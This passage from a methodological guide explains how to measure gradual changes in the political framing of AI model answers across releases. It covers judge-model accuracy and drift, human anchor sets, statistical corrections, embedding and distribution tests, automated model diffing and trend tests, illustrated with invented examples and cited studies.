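Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied far more systems but asked a simpler question, whether a summary has a frame at all. They used 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude. In one case, the human-written summary reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A system's summary of the same article described a country "hit by a growing scandal". Both could be accurate, but only the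 system's version tells readers how to judge the event.

Three OpenAI models labelled every summary as framed or not framed, and each summary received the majority label. Pastorino and Moosavi then used expert labels for 320 summaries to correct the totals. They estimated that people had framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science. Nearly all of the most capable models had a higher rate than people on political news, and many did on health and science.

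Models with extra training on this kind of summary framed less often than their base versions, by 8 to 19 percentage points. A company's next round of training could therefore change how often a model frames the news without anyone intending it. However, a yes-or-no label cannot show a change from one frame to another. If all of release A's summaries stressed separated families and all of release E's stressed public cost, both would score 100%.

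### Swapped pairs and a baseline for harmless changes

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) tested whether seven open-weight models treat countries evenly. Each of its 5,600 prompt pairs describes one event twice, with the countries' roles reversed. For example, in one version Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians, and in the other Ukrainian forces do the same to Russians. The model has to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the attacker or defend the target.

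A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers in each pair on five dimensions and scored the inconsistency in each from 0 to 3:

- framing, meaning loaded or neutral language
- severity, or how serious the harm appears, including any hedging
- argument, or how much reasoning each side gets
- normative reasoning, or which legal standards the answer applies
- attribution, or whom it holds responsible.

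"Framing" is narrower here than in Entman's definition, which would also cover severity and attribution. An evaluator using these scores to study frames should look at all three.

Half of the 32 country pairs were in conflict or had political tensions. The other half were controls, either fictional pairs or real ones with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Every model treated the two countries less evenly in pairs with conflict or tension than in the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points out of a total of 15. On average, the gap was largest in framing, followed by attribution and severity.

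Abboud and colleagues also measured how much answers differ when nothing important has changed. They added "please" to the first line of some prompts without changing the countries, and had the judge compare the new answers with the old ones. For countries in conflict or tension, the total score was 2.54 after this rewording and 3.78 after swapping the countries, so about two-thirds of the raw score did not come from the swap. The proportion varied by dimension. The argument score was mostly noise, at 0.94 after rewording and 1.10 after swapping, while the framing score roughly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.62.

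Refusals to accept a premise affect the total scores. In 22.3% of the main pairs, Qwen3.5-122B disputed the premise for only one of the two countries, for instance by saying that the events had not happened. Its score was 4.96 across all the main pairs, but 3.27 on those where it accepted both versions. A release that only stopped disputing premises would look much more even-handed, so this behaviour should be counted separately.

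The experiment covers one version of each model, but an evaluator could repeat it for every release. On immigration, the pairs might swap Ukrainian and Honduran migrants, with two fictional nationalities as controls. Each release would also need its own rewording baseline. Suppose the framing score for swapped pairs rises from 0.50 in release A to 0.70 in release E, while the score for rewording rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The gap between the two scores is 0.20 in both releases, so release E is less consistent in general but no less even-handed between the two nationalities.

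The design can also compare releases directly, by giving the judge release A's and release E's answers to the same question and having it score how differently they treat migrants, taxpayers and the state. The baseline would again come from rewording the question within each release. Since these scores measure the size of a difference and not its direction, the judge must also record which side does better in which answer, and should do so once with the answers in each order. When Abboud and colleagues reversed the order, their judge changed which country it considered favoured on a given dimension in about 21% of the pairs where it had named one both times.

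### How well judge models apply a codebook

The mpox study by Kunjar and colleagues shows how much accuracy can depend on the frame. Two people and several models looked for seven frames in 100 news articles. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement in much the same way as Krippendorff's alpha:

| Frame | People, round 1 | People, round 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 8B |
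|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial disparities and the name "monkeypox" | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Human-interest stories | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Sexual stigma and transmission | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Epidemic preparedness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Average of all seven | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Claude did about as well as people did before they discussed their disagreements. Discussion greatly improved the people's agreement, but giving the models feedback from human coders did not have a similar effect. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the reference labels came from one of the two coders. The sample is also small. Human-interest stories occurred in only nine of the 100 articles, so a few labels could change that row considerably. Newer models may do better, but evaluators would need to test them on the frames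 and texts in their own study to find out.

The two open-weight models, GPT-OSS and Llama, produced many false positives, reporting frames that weren't there. This is a particular problem for frames that have only begun to appear. Suppose that a judge correctly flags 85% of the answers that contain a frame but also wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If the frame's true share doubles from 3% to 6%, the share the judge reports rises only from about 12% to 14.5%, which looks like a minor fluctuation. At a true share of 3%, about four-fifths of the judge's positive labels are mistakes.

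A judge that places texts on a political scale can fail in a different way, by labelling too many of them "centre". In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models label 12,000 news articles that AllSides had classified as left, centre or right in equal numbers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 48% accurate, compared with 33% for random guessing, and all five commercial models chose "centre" too often. The AllSides labels are themselves debatable, so some of the disagreement may not be model error.

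In a second experiment, the nine models summarized 1,000 articles with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning, and Gemini 3 Pro labelled the summaries. When a label did not match the instructions, it was usually "centre". Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models write cautiously. But the experiment does not show whether this caused the mismatches or Gemini mislabelled the summaries, since Gemini had also overused "centre" when it labelled the news articles.

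Such a judge would probably label both invented answers "centre", because each says that people disagree and mentions both sides. If an answer drifted slowly to the right over five releases, the label might never change, or it might change in a single release when the answer crossed the judge's boundary between "centre" and "right". Both problems are less likely if the judge is asked which frames an answer contains, and in what order, instead of where it falls between left and right.

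### When the measuring instrument drifts

Coders' fatigue, like their growing experience, can look like drift. Kunjar and colleagues mention that coders tire when they work with long documents and long codebooks. A tired coder may stop looking for rare frames, and if the releases are coded in chronological order, those frames will seem to disappear from later releases. The evaluator can mix the releases together, and can also repeat some of the first week's answers in the last week to check whether the coders give them the same labels.

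With a judge model, the danger is an update. Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy for a given frame. Sensitivity is the share of answers with the frame that the judge marks, and specificity is the share of answers without the frame that it correctly leaves unmarked. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard equation for what the evaluator will observe:

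observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Suppose that the true share of answers with the public-cost frame rises from 30% in release A to 42% in release E. One invented judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and its replacement has 0.95 and 0.88:

| | True share | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 30% | 32.5% | 36.9% |
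| Release E | 42% | 41.5% | 46.9% |

The old judge measures a rise of 9 points instead of the true 12, because its errors partly cancel the difference between the releases. If the company behind the judge updates it while the model under study stays the same, a true rate of 30% is measured as 32.5% before the update and 36.9% after it, a false drift of more than 4 points. An evaluator who scored release A with the old judge and release E with the new one would report a rise of 14.4 points. An update can also hide drift. A stricter judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 would give 32.3% for release E, almost the same as the old judge's 32.5% for release A.

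Real updates have effects of this kind. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge of chatbot answers and summaries. Average scores rose on all but one criterion, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing only the instructions had a larger effect. When Li told the original judge to reserve top marks for flawless work, average scores for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23.

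A newer model is not always a stricter judge than the version it replaces. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how adjacent versions of three open-weight models scored proposals for machine learning research. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on proposals chosen for the test, but not clearly stricter on a larger pool. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 had and strong ones higher, so no single adjustment could convert one version's scores into the other's.

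Mistral-Small 3.2 did worst, giving 93% of the proposals the same score while writing a specific justification for each. Someone who checked the judge by reading a few of its explanations would have found nothing wrong. The same version could still separate good work from bad when it reviewed code, so a judge's performance on one task is weak evidence of its performance on another.

*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a fixed judge comes to agree less with people because the texts it scores have changed. In a study of successive releases, the texts change by design. If release E states the public-cost frame less directly than release A did, the same judge may miss it more often, and the frame will seem to fade.

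### Keeping the judge steady

The safest judge is an open-weight model that the evaluator has downloaded, because no company can update or withdraw that copy. The instructions, codebook and temperature have to stay fixed too. This choice may reduce accuracy, since the open-weight models were less accurate than Claude in the mpox study. Still, a steady error distorts the measured change less than a shifting one. The old judge in the invented example understates the rise in public cost, but its errors don't create a false rise.

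An anchor set, a fixed collection of answers with trusted human labels, shows whether the judge has changed. The judge labels the set again with every new batch. Because the answers and their human labels stay the same, Li points out, only a change in the judge can shift the results beyond their normal fluctuation. The evaluator should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately, because false positives and false negatives can offset each other in the overall rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but its overall rate shifted by only 4 percentage points.

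Small anchor sets miss small changes. In Li's simulations of continuous monitoring, a set of 50 anchors, with one rescored after every 20 new items, detected the change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and a check after every five items, the detection rate was 100% for chatbot answers and 83% for summaries. For frames, the set's composition matters as much as its size. If only 10 of 200 anchors contain a frame, one different label changes the measured sensitivity for that frame by 10 percentage points, so the set should include rare frames more often than they naturally occur. It should also include ordinary answers as well as clear-cut ones, since Gemma's apparent strictness shrank by almost two-thirds outside the specially chosen set.

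Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Li followed the common practice of running an ordinary significance test after every new observation, and the test raised an alarm in 75% of simulated streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative test remains valid however often the evaluator checks the results. An evaluator who checks the judge once per release can use an ordinary test, but one who monitors a chatbot every week should use a test like Li's.

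In Zhang and Yang's approach, the response to a new judge depends on how it scores the anchors. If it is uniformly stricter or more lenient, the evaluator can adjust its scores. If it ranks texts differently, the evaluator has to have them all scored again. If it no longer distinguishes between texts, the evaluator should not use it.

Whenever the judge changes, rescoring all the answers is a good default. The new judge labels the stored answers from releases A to E in one session and in mixed order, so the same errors apply to every release. In the invented example, the results would be 36.9% for release A and 46.9% for release E, a rise of 10 points, none of it caused by the change of judge. This works only if the evaluator has kept the full text of the answers.

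The judge should not receive the release names because, like a human coder, it may associate a name such as "newest release" with improvement. The closest evidence comes from Abboud and colleagues, who hid the countries' names from the judge. The average score for the main pairs fell by only 0.25 points out of 15, but the judge's choice of favoured country changed more. Among the cases where it named a favoured country, it named Israel in 78% with the names visible and 50% with them hidden. Hiding the names also removes relevant knowledge, so the change does not prove prejudice.

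Thorough masking requires replacing more than names. When Abboud and colleagues replaced only the names, a judge could still identify both countries in about 45% of pairs. When they also replaced capitals, leaders and characteristic places, the judge could identify both in about 10%. For model answers, thorough masking means removing mentions of the model or its maker, dates and distinctive formatting.

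Using a second judge from another developer shows which results depend on the choice of judge. *Poli-Bias* used the Chinese model GLM-4.7 as its second judge. GLM-4.7 scored every model 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did, but it ranked the models almost identically and led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. An evaluator should trust differences between releases that appear in both judges' scores, rather than either judge's absolute scores.

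But two judges can make the same error. The commercial models in the study by Kennedy and colleagues all overused "centre", and all but DeepSeek agreed with one another fairly well. Only human labels can reveal a shared error like this, and the labellers must not see the judge's verdicts first. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people's labels towards it.

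### Correcting the remaining error

With enough human labels, the evaluator can correct the judge's totals. People label a random sample of the answers, and comparing their labels with the judge's gives its sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which solves the earlier equation for the true share:

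true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For release A and the old judge, this is (0.325 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.225 / 0.75, or 30%. For the new judge, it is 0.249 / 0.83, which is also 30%, so the false drift disappears.

The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, because the formula then magnifies every error in the other figures. The correction can also fail when there are too few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating specificity in one dataset, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero.

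The correction is more precise for changes between releases than for the level in a single release. If people have labelled 200 answers, 60 of them with the public-cost frame, uncertainty about the judge's accuracy adds a margin of about ±6 points to release A's corrected 30%, but less than ±2 points to the 12-point rise from release A to release E. Most of the error is the same for both releases, so it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one percentage from the other.

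Pastorino and Moosavi corrected their totals in a way that looks similar but is risky for measuring drift. Experts found a frame in 77.8% of the summaries that the three models had marked as framed and in 16.3% of those marked as not framed, so the researchers counted each summary as 0.778 or 0.163 of a framed summary. These proportions depend on how common framing is, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the invented example, the equivalent values for release A are 0.785 and 0.067. Applying them to release E gives a corrected share of 36.5% instead of the true 42%, which would miss about half of the drift.

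Using the Rogan–Gladen formula with one set of human labels for all releases assumes that the judge makes the same errors on each release. A new style of writing can change those errors, so the remedy is to have people label a sample from each release.

The evaluator can then use another method from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. In its simplest form, the estimate for a release is the share of sampled answers in which people found the frame, plus the judge's share for the remaining answers, minus the judge's share for the sample. If people find the public-cost frame in 44% of a sample from release E, and the judge finds it in 43% of that sample and 41.5% of the remaining answers, the estimate is 44 + 41.5 − 43, or 42.5%. If people label 200 answers per release, they would have to label 1,000 for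 the whole series.

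## Comparing whole answers without a list of frames

A codebook can only show changes that its designers anticipated or that coders happen to describe in the open category. Other methods compare whole answers without a list of frames. Some measure the distance between answers, some test whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, and some have a language model describe the differences in plain words.

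### Embeddings and cosine distance

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a program computes from a text. Developers train the program to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), which studies how much repeated answers vary, notes that counting shared words flags harmless paraphrases as differences and can miss a change of meaning.

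The usual measure of how far apart two embeddings u and v are is the cosine distance:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The product u · v is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. ‖u‖ is the length of u pictured as an arrow, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The distance is 0 if the two arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), u · v is 6 and both lengths are √10, so the distance is 1 − 6/10, or 0.4.

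Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that the average answer in the invented series moved in equal steps from (3, 1) for release A to (1, 3) for release E. The evaluator could measure each release's distance from the average of all five, which is (2, 2), or from release A:

| Distance from | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all releases | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
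| Release A | 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

In the first row, releases A and E look the same, although they are the furthest apart. The second row avoids this, but the drift seems to speed up, from 0.02 between A and B to 0.16 between D and E, even though the steps were equal. This happens because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle between the arrows.

The distance also doesn't show what changed. A distance of 0.05 could come from a new frame or from a habit of opening with an apology, and it doesn't show the political direction of the change. Embeddings also tend to capture what a text is about better than how it is written. When Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for texts in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops instead of one that repeated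 itself.

Two answers that differ only in saying "undocumented" or "illegal" may get almost the same embedding. An evaluator can check this by swapping the terms in some of release A's answers and measuring how far the embeddings move. If they move less than embeddings normally differ between repeated answers to the same question, comparing embeddings will not detect the swap, and the evaluator will have to count the terms instead.

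### Daily answers through an election campaign

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, by Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, used cosine distance to track political answers over time. The researchers questioned 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 forms, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front, for a total of 12,606 prompts. MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory involved in the project, reports over 16 million answers in *Peering inside political AI*.

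The study asked two main kinds of questions. Answers to the 158 time-independent questions (which it calls "endogenous"), such as one about the debate over a given issue before 2024, should not have depended on the campaign. A change in these answers therefore points to the model or the software around it. Answers to the 415 event-dependent questions ("exogenous"), such as which candidate voters thought would handle the economy best, could reasonably change with the news. Eight of the models had no internet access, so the day's news could not directly explain changes in their answers to either kind. The researchers also asked 32 questions on mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, which can serve as control topics.

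Cen and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding of 384 numbers. They measured each embedding's distance from the average embedding of the same model's answers to the same question over the whole period, then averaged these distances within groups of questions. A lasting change usually appears as a step in the graph of these averages over time. But a change halfway through the period, around September 17, could have gone unnoticed, because the old and new answers would have been equally far from the average embedding.

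There were steps on three dates:

- On September 3, several Claude and GPT models changed, but Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. The step was clear in predictions and exit-poll questions but not in questions about the election process.
- On September 24, there was another step without a clear cause. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it appeared only in answers to event-dependent questions.
- On October 2, GPT-4o changed because OpenAI switched that name from its May snapshot to its August one.

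A new model probably didn't cause the steps in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the researchers used a dated snapshot. When models from two companies change on the same day, the cause may be something they share, such as the software that sends the questions. The Perplexity model in the audit changed on September 3 too, so the researchers may have edited their software that day, though this is only a guess.

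Small changes in wording can produce a step. Before September 3, when asked how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began with "It's not possible to accurately predict specific vote percentages". Afterwards it began with "I apologize, but I cannot predict future election results with any certainty". Both answers refuse for similar reasons, but small changes like this one recurred across many questions, which made the step statistically clear.

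Another change is closer to a shift in framing. On September 23, the same model wrote that its forecast of opinions about Kamala Harris "still reflects a net unfavorable rating". The next day, it wrote that the forecast reflected "the challenges she faces in public perception". The second wording is kinder to Harris, but cosine distance does not distinguish this change from an added apology.

The distances did change with emphasis in some cases. When the researchers asked about the health care debate as a Democrat and as a Republican, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made similar points but changed their order, emphasis and some of the wording. Across all the models and identities, such answers averaged about 0.08 apart or more, though part of that was ordinary variation between answers.

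That variation was larger than expected, because the researchers had set the temperature to zero, which should have made the models answer the same question in the same way every day. Gemini 1.0 Pro varied more than some others. When asked for recent stories about Joe Biden that might affect the election, it mentioned his poll numbers and an investigation of his son on one date, and classified documents, his age and the economy on a later date. Neither answer reflected current events. An evaluator with only one answer from each date could easily have reported a new frame.

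Cen and colleagues could not explain the variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely source. Servers process many users' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculation, as can the hardware that runs them. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

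To save money, the researchers cut answers off after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and this caused one anomaly in the results. Models with internet access often began by restating the question and reached the limit before answering it, which made their answers look more alike than they were. A rise in such incomplete answers may also explain a sudden shift in the results for the online version of GPT-4o in mid-October. The researchers plotted each model separately because they did not consider the size of the distances meaningful, so the graphs show when a model changed but not which model changed most.

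### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

Averaging embeddings can hide a change. If release A always gave a balanced answer, while release E gave strongly pro-family answers half the time and strongly anti-immigration answers the other half, their average embeddings could be close. A distribution test compares the full range of answers, not just their averages. The most common one for this purpose uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

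The evaluator begins by choosing a similarity score, which statisticians call a kernel. The next step is to calculate the average similarity between two answers from release A, between two answers from release E, and between one answer from each. If the releases answer alike, a mixed pair will be as similar on average as a pair from the same release. The squared MMD measures the shortfall:

MMD² = (average within A) + (average within E) − 2 × (average between A and E)

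In an invented example, the similarity is 1 if two answers open with the same consideration and 0 otherwise. Release A's answers open with families 60% of the time and with cost 40% of the time, while release E's do so 30% and 70% of the time. The probability that two answers match is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 within release A, 0.58 within release E, and 0.46 for one answer from each. MMD² is therefore 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. *AgentProv* (2026) uses an all-or-nothing score of this kind to compare which tools AI agents choose.

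That score requires categories. For whole answers, the evaluator can calculate similarity from embeddings, as *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does:

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

Two identical embeddings score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance between embeddings grows. The paper sets σ² to the median squared distance between pairs, so a pair at the median distance scores about 0.61. As with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, shuffling the release labels shows whether an MMD could be due to chance.

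Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used MMD to check whether companies that rent out open-weight models serve the models they advertise, since a company might save money by running a compressed version. The test measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both had the same character or word fragment. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it caught the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The researchers then tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from the original model's. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

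The test also detected extra training on computer code when the prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles. A significant difference in answers on immigration could likewise come from training unrelated to immigration.

Newer tests are cheaper or more sensitive, but they reveal even less about the text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) applies to open-weight models that the evaluator can also run. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the evaluator takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks the service's answer among them. If the service and the local copy are the same model, every rank should be equally common over many prompts.

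Chauvin and colleagues prompt a model with the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to possible first words of its reply, which some services disclose. They then test whether the average probabilities have changed. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. They monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 36 likely changes at six of the providers.

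None of these tests identifies the cause of a difference it detects. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression and a new system prompt among the possible changes. The tests are well suited to checking that a supposedly fixed snapshot has stayed the same, or to detecting unannounced changes in a chatbot.

A significant result is of little use for comparing two announced releases, because different models nearly always differ in some way. Gao and colleagues' test distinguished every pair of models they tried 100% of the time, except for some pairs within the Llama family. The size of the MMD is more useful. If it is much larger for questions about immigration than for questions about rinsing rice, the change probably goes beyond general style.

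### Having a model describe the differences

To find out what changed, someone has to read the answers. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o for part of this work. GPT-4o read small batches of answers by two models to the same prompts and proposed traits on which they differed, such as formal versus friendly. Two other models then judged which answer in each pair had more of the trait. The researchers dropped traits on which the judges disagreed or that did not distinguish the two models being compared. They then had GPT-4o look for new traits in the pairs of answers that the remaining traits failed to tell apart. The final traits distinguished Llama 3 from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

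Dunlap and colleagues also ran the method on answers by people and by ChatGPT that 200 human readers had already compared. It found most of the differences the readers had noticed, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts and took questions too literally. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o failed to detect these because they are weaknesses of GPT models in general. The method can also produce different traits from one run to the next.

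A proposing model could have political blind spots too. It might describe the change from release A to release E as "more attention to fiscal realities" or as "less sympathy for families". Both descriptions could predict equally well which release wrote an answer, so a successful test would not show that the description was neutral. Using proposing models from different developers helps, and a person should rewrite the descriptions in terms of what the answers contain.

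Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made the testing stricter. They group prompts by topic. For each group, one model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how they differ. Another model then reads the description and a single answer to a prompt the first model did not see. Without knowing the answer's source, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits each side of the description. A statistical correction limits the expected share of false findings among those reported to about 5%.

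In one experiment, researchers changed ten facts inside a small Llama model. A yes-or-no questionnaire on its attitudes showed almost no effect, but in longer answers the model now often presented entertainers as political figures, with references to Albania or the USSR.

Another experiment compared a model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. None of 135 proposed differences in personality and values passed the test, which suggests that the method does not produce false differences when there are hardly any real ones. On prompts about people and other named subjects, about 10 of 50 proposed differences passed, mostly because the retrained model gave vaguer or less accurate answers.

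A description can pass the test even if parts of it are false, because passing shows only that the description helps to identify the model. The descriptions often combine several differences in tone, style and content. If one said that release E "is more formal and blames migrants more often", it might pass because of the formality alone. An evaluator should split such a description and test each part separately.

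The prompts also limit what these methods can find. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried to detect a model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman. Neither of the two methods they compared found it using 1,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot users. Few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption, and even those rarely did. Likewise, an evaluator looking for changes in who gets the blame for illegal immigration needs prompts that invite the model to discuss causes.

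The same researchers compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, an undocumented change. Such formatting differences are easy to spot and may obscure all others, so the evaluator should remove formatting before looking for changes in framing.

Another approach examines a language model's internal activity as it reads the answers, rather than asking it to describe them. Jiang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks this activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts, such as dogs. They passed answers through one Llama model, recorded which features were active, and compared how often each appeared. Each feature has a label that people can read, unlike the numbers in an ordinary embedding.

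They applied this method to the answers that five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, gave to 1,000 general prompts. Acknowledging trade-offs or criticisms became more common with each generation, while personalized offers to continue the conversation appeared only from GPT-4.1 onwards. A judge model confirmed these trends. They searched for features that became more common, so to find a disappearing frame, an evaluator would have to repeat the search for features that became less common. The method also cannot find a concept for which the autoencoder has no feature.

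### Screening, describing and confirming

These methods work best when the evaluator first measures distances to screen for differences, then identifies those differences, and finally codes fresh answers to confirm them.

Interpreting a screening result requires a scale for the differences it measures. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, sets this scale by testing the instrument on cases with known results: two samples from the same model should show no difference, and models trained on more harmful advice should show larger differences. For the invented series, the evaluator could compare two sets of release A's answers, then repeat the comparison after moving the sentence on public cost to the front in 5%, 10% and 20% of one set. If the test reliably detects only the 20% edit, a result of "no change" does not rule out a smaller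 change.

The evaluator should screen each issue and task separately. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that two of seven kinds of behaviour had clearly shifted, although the overall score had not changed. If users can choose whether the model reasons before answering, the evaluator should test both settings. One of Kaplan's models showed almost no effect of harmful training when it reasoned first, but with reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew.

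If screening finds a difference, the evaluator can have a model propose descriptions of it from the answers to half of the questions. The evaluator then tests those descriptions on the other half and reads the answers that fit each one best and worst. A description that passes these checks becomes a rule in the codebook. For example, "more attention to fiscal realities" might become "presents immigrants as a cost to taxpayers or services".

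Coders then apply the rule to new answers from all five releases, including B, C and D, which were not used to find the difference. Reusing the old answers would exaggerate the change, because the evaluator selected it partly for how large it looked in them. After choosing two behaviours from the preliminary run, Kaplan likewise wrote new questions for both and reported only the results from those. If a release has been withdrawn, stored answers must replace new ones, so it is wise to set some aside before screening begins.

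Even if screening finds nothing, the evaluator should apply the original codebook and count the preregistered terms, because a switch from "undocumented" to "illegal" may barely change an answer's embedding.

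## Telling gradual drift from noise and from single steps

After coding the answers, the evaluator has a percentage for each frame in each release. These percentages would vary a little even if the model never changed, and any of the judge model's errors that remain after correction add to the variation. Gradual drift is hard to detect because each change is small enough to look like noise.

### Small steps that add up

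Suppose that the evaluator of the invented series has 400 answers from each release and finds the public-cost frame in these shares of them:

| Release | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the frame | 120 | 132 | 144 | 156 | 168 |
| Share | 30% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 42% |

Assume for now that the answers are independent, as if each came from a different question. The standard error of the difference between two shares p and q, each based on n answers, is then:

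SE = √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

For releases A and B, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 percentage points, so the rise of 3 points has a z-score of only 0.9. Two batches of 400 answers from release A alone would differ by 3 points or more about a third of the time, so the change from A to B does not exceed the noise floor.

The other three steps also have z-scores of about 0.9. An evaluator who compares each release only with the one before will therefore find no significant change at any of the four steps. But release E is 12 points above release A, with a z-score of about 3.6, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

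Collecting more answers would help, but it would take a great many. The number needed from each release to detect a difference δ with 80% probability, using the usual 5% test, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / δ²

Reliably detecting a step from 30% to 33% requires roughly 3,750 answers per release. With 400 answers per release, the test would detect it only about 15% of the time.

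Comparing every release with a fixed baseline takes much less work. The baseline is usually the oldest release for which the evaluator has answers. The evaluator should choose it before seeing the results, because picking the release with the lowest share afterwards would exaggerate the rise.

A trend test also uses the releases in between. The Cochran–Armitage test gives each release a weight that reflects its place in the series, here −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and multiplies the number of answers with the frame by that weight:

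z = Σ tⱼxⱼ / √(p̄(1 − p̄) n Σ tⱼ²)

Here tⱼ is the weight of release j, xⱼ is its number of answers with the frame, and p̄ is the share of answers with the frame across all releases, 36%. The weighted counts add up to 120. If there were no trend, the sum would average zero with a standard deviation of about 30, so z is about 3.9. The estimated trend is 3 points per release, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 4.5.

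The test would give a result near zero for a frame that became more common up to release C and then declined to its old level. A significant result also does not show that the change was gradual. If the share had stayed at 30% through release C and jumped to 42% at release D, z would be even higher, at 4.8.

### Repeated answers to the same prompt

The 400 answers are not really independent if they come from 40 prompts with 10 answers each. A prompt that mentions hospitals may draw out the public-cost frame nearly every time, while one about school friendships hardly ever does, so the tenth answer to a prompt adds less information than the first. The variance of a release's share grows by a factor called the design effect:

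design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With 10 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 400 answers give about as much information as 108 independent ones. Standard errors grow by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. The z-score for releases A and E falls from 3.6 to about 1.85, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. The trend test statistic falls to about 2.05, which is barely significant.

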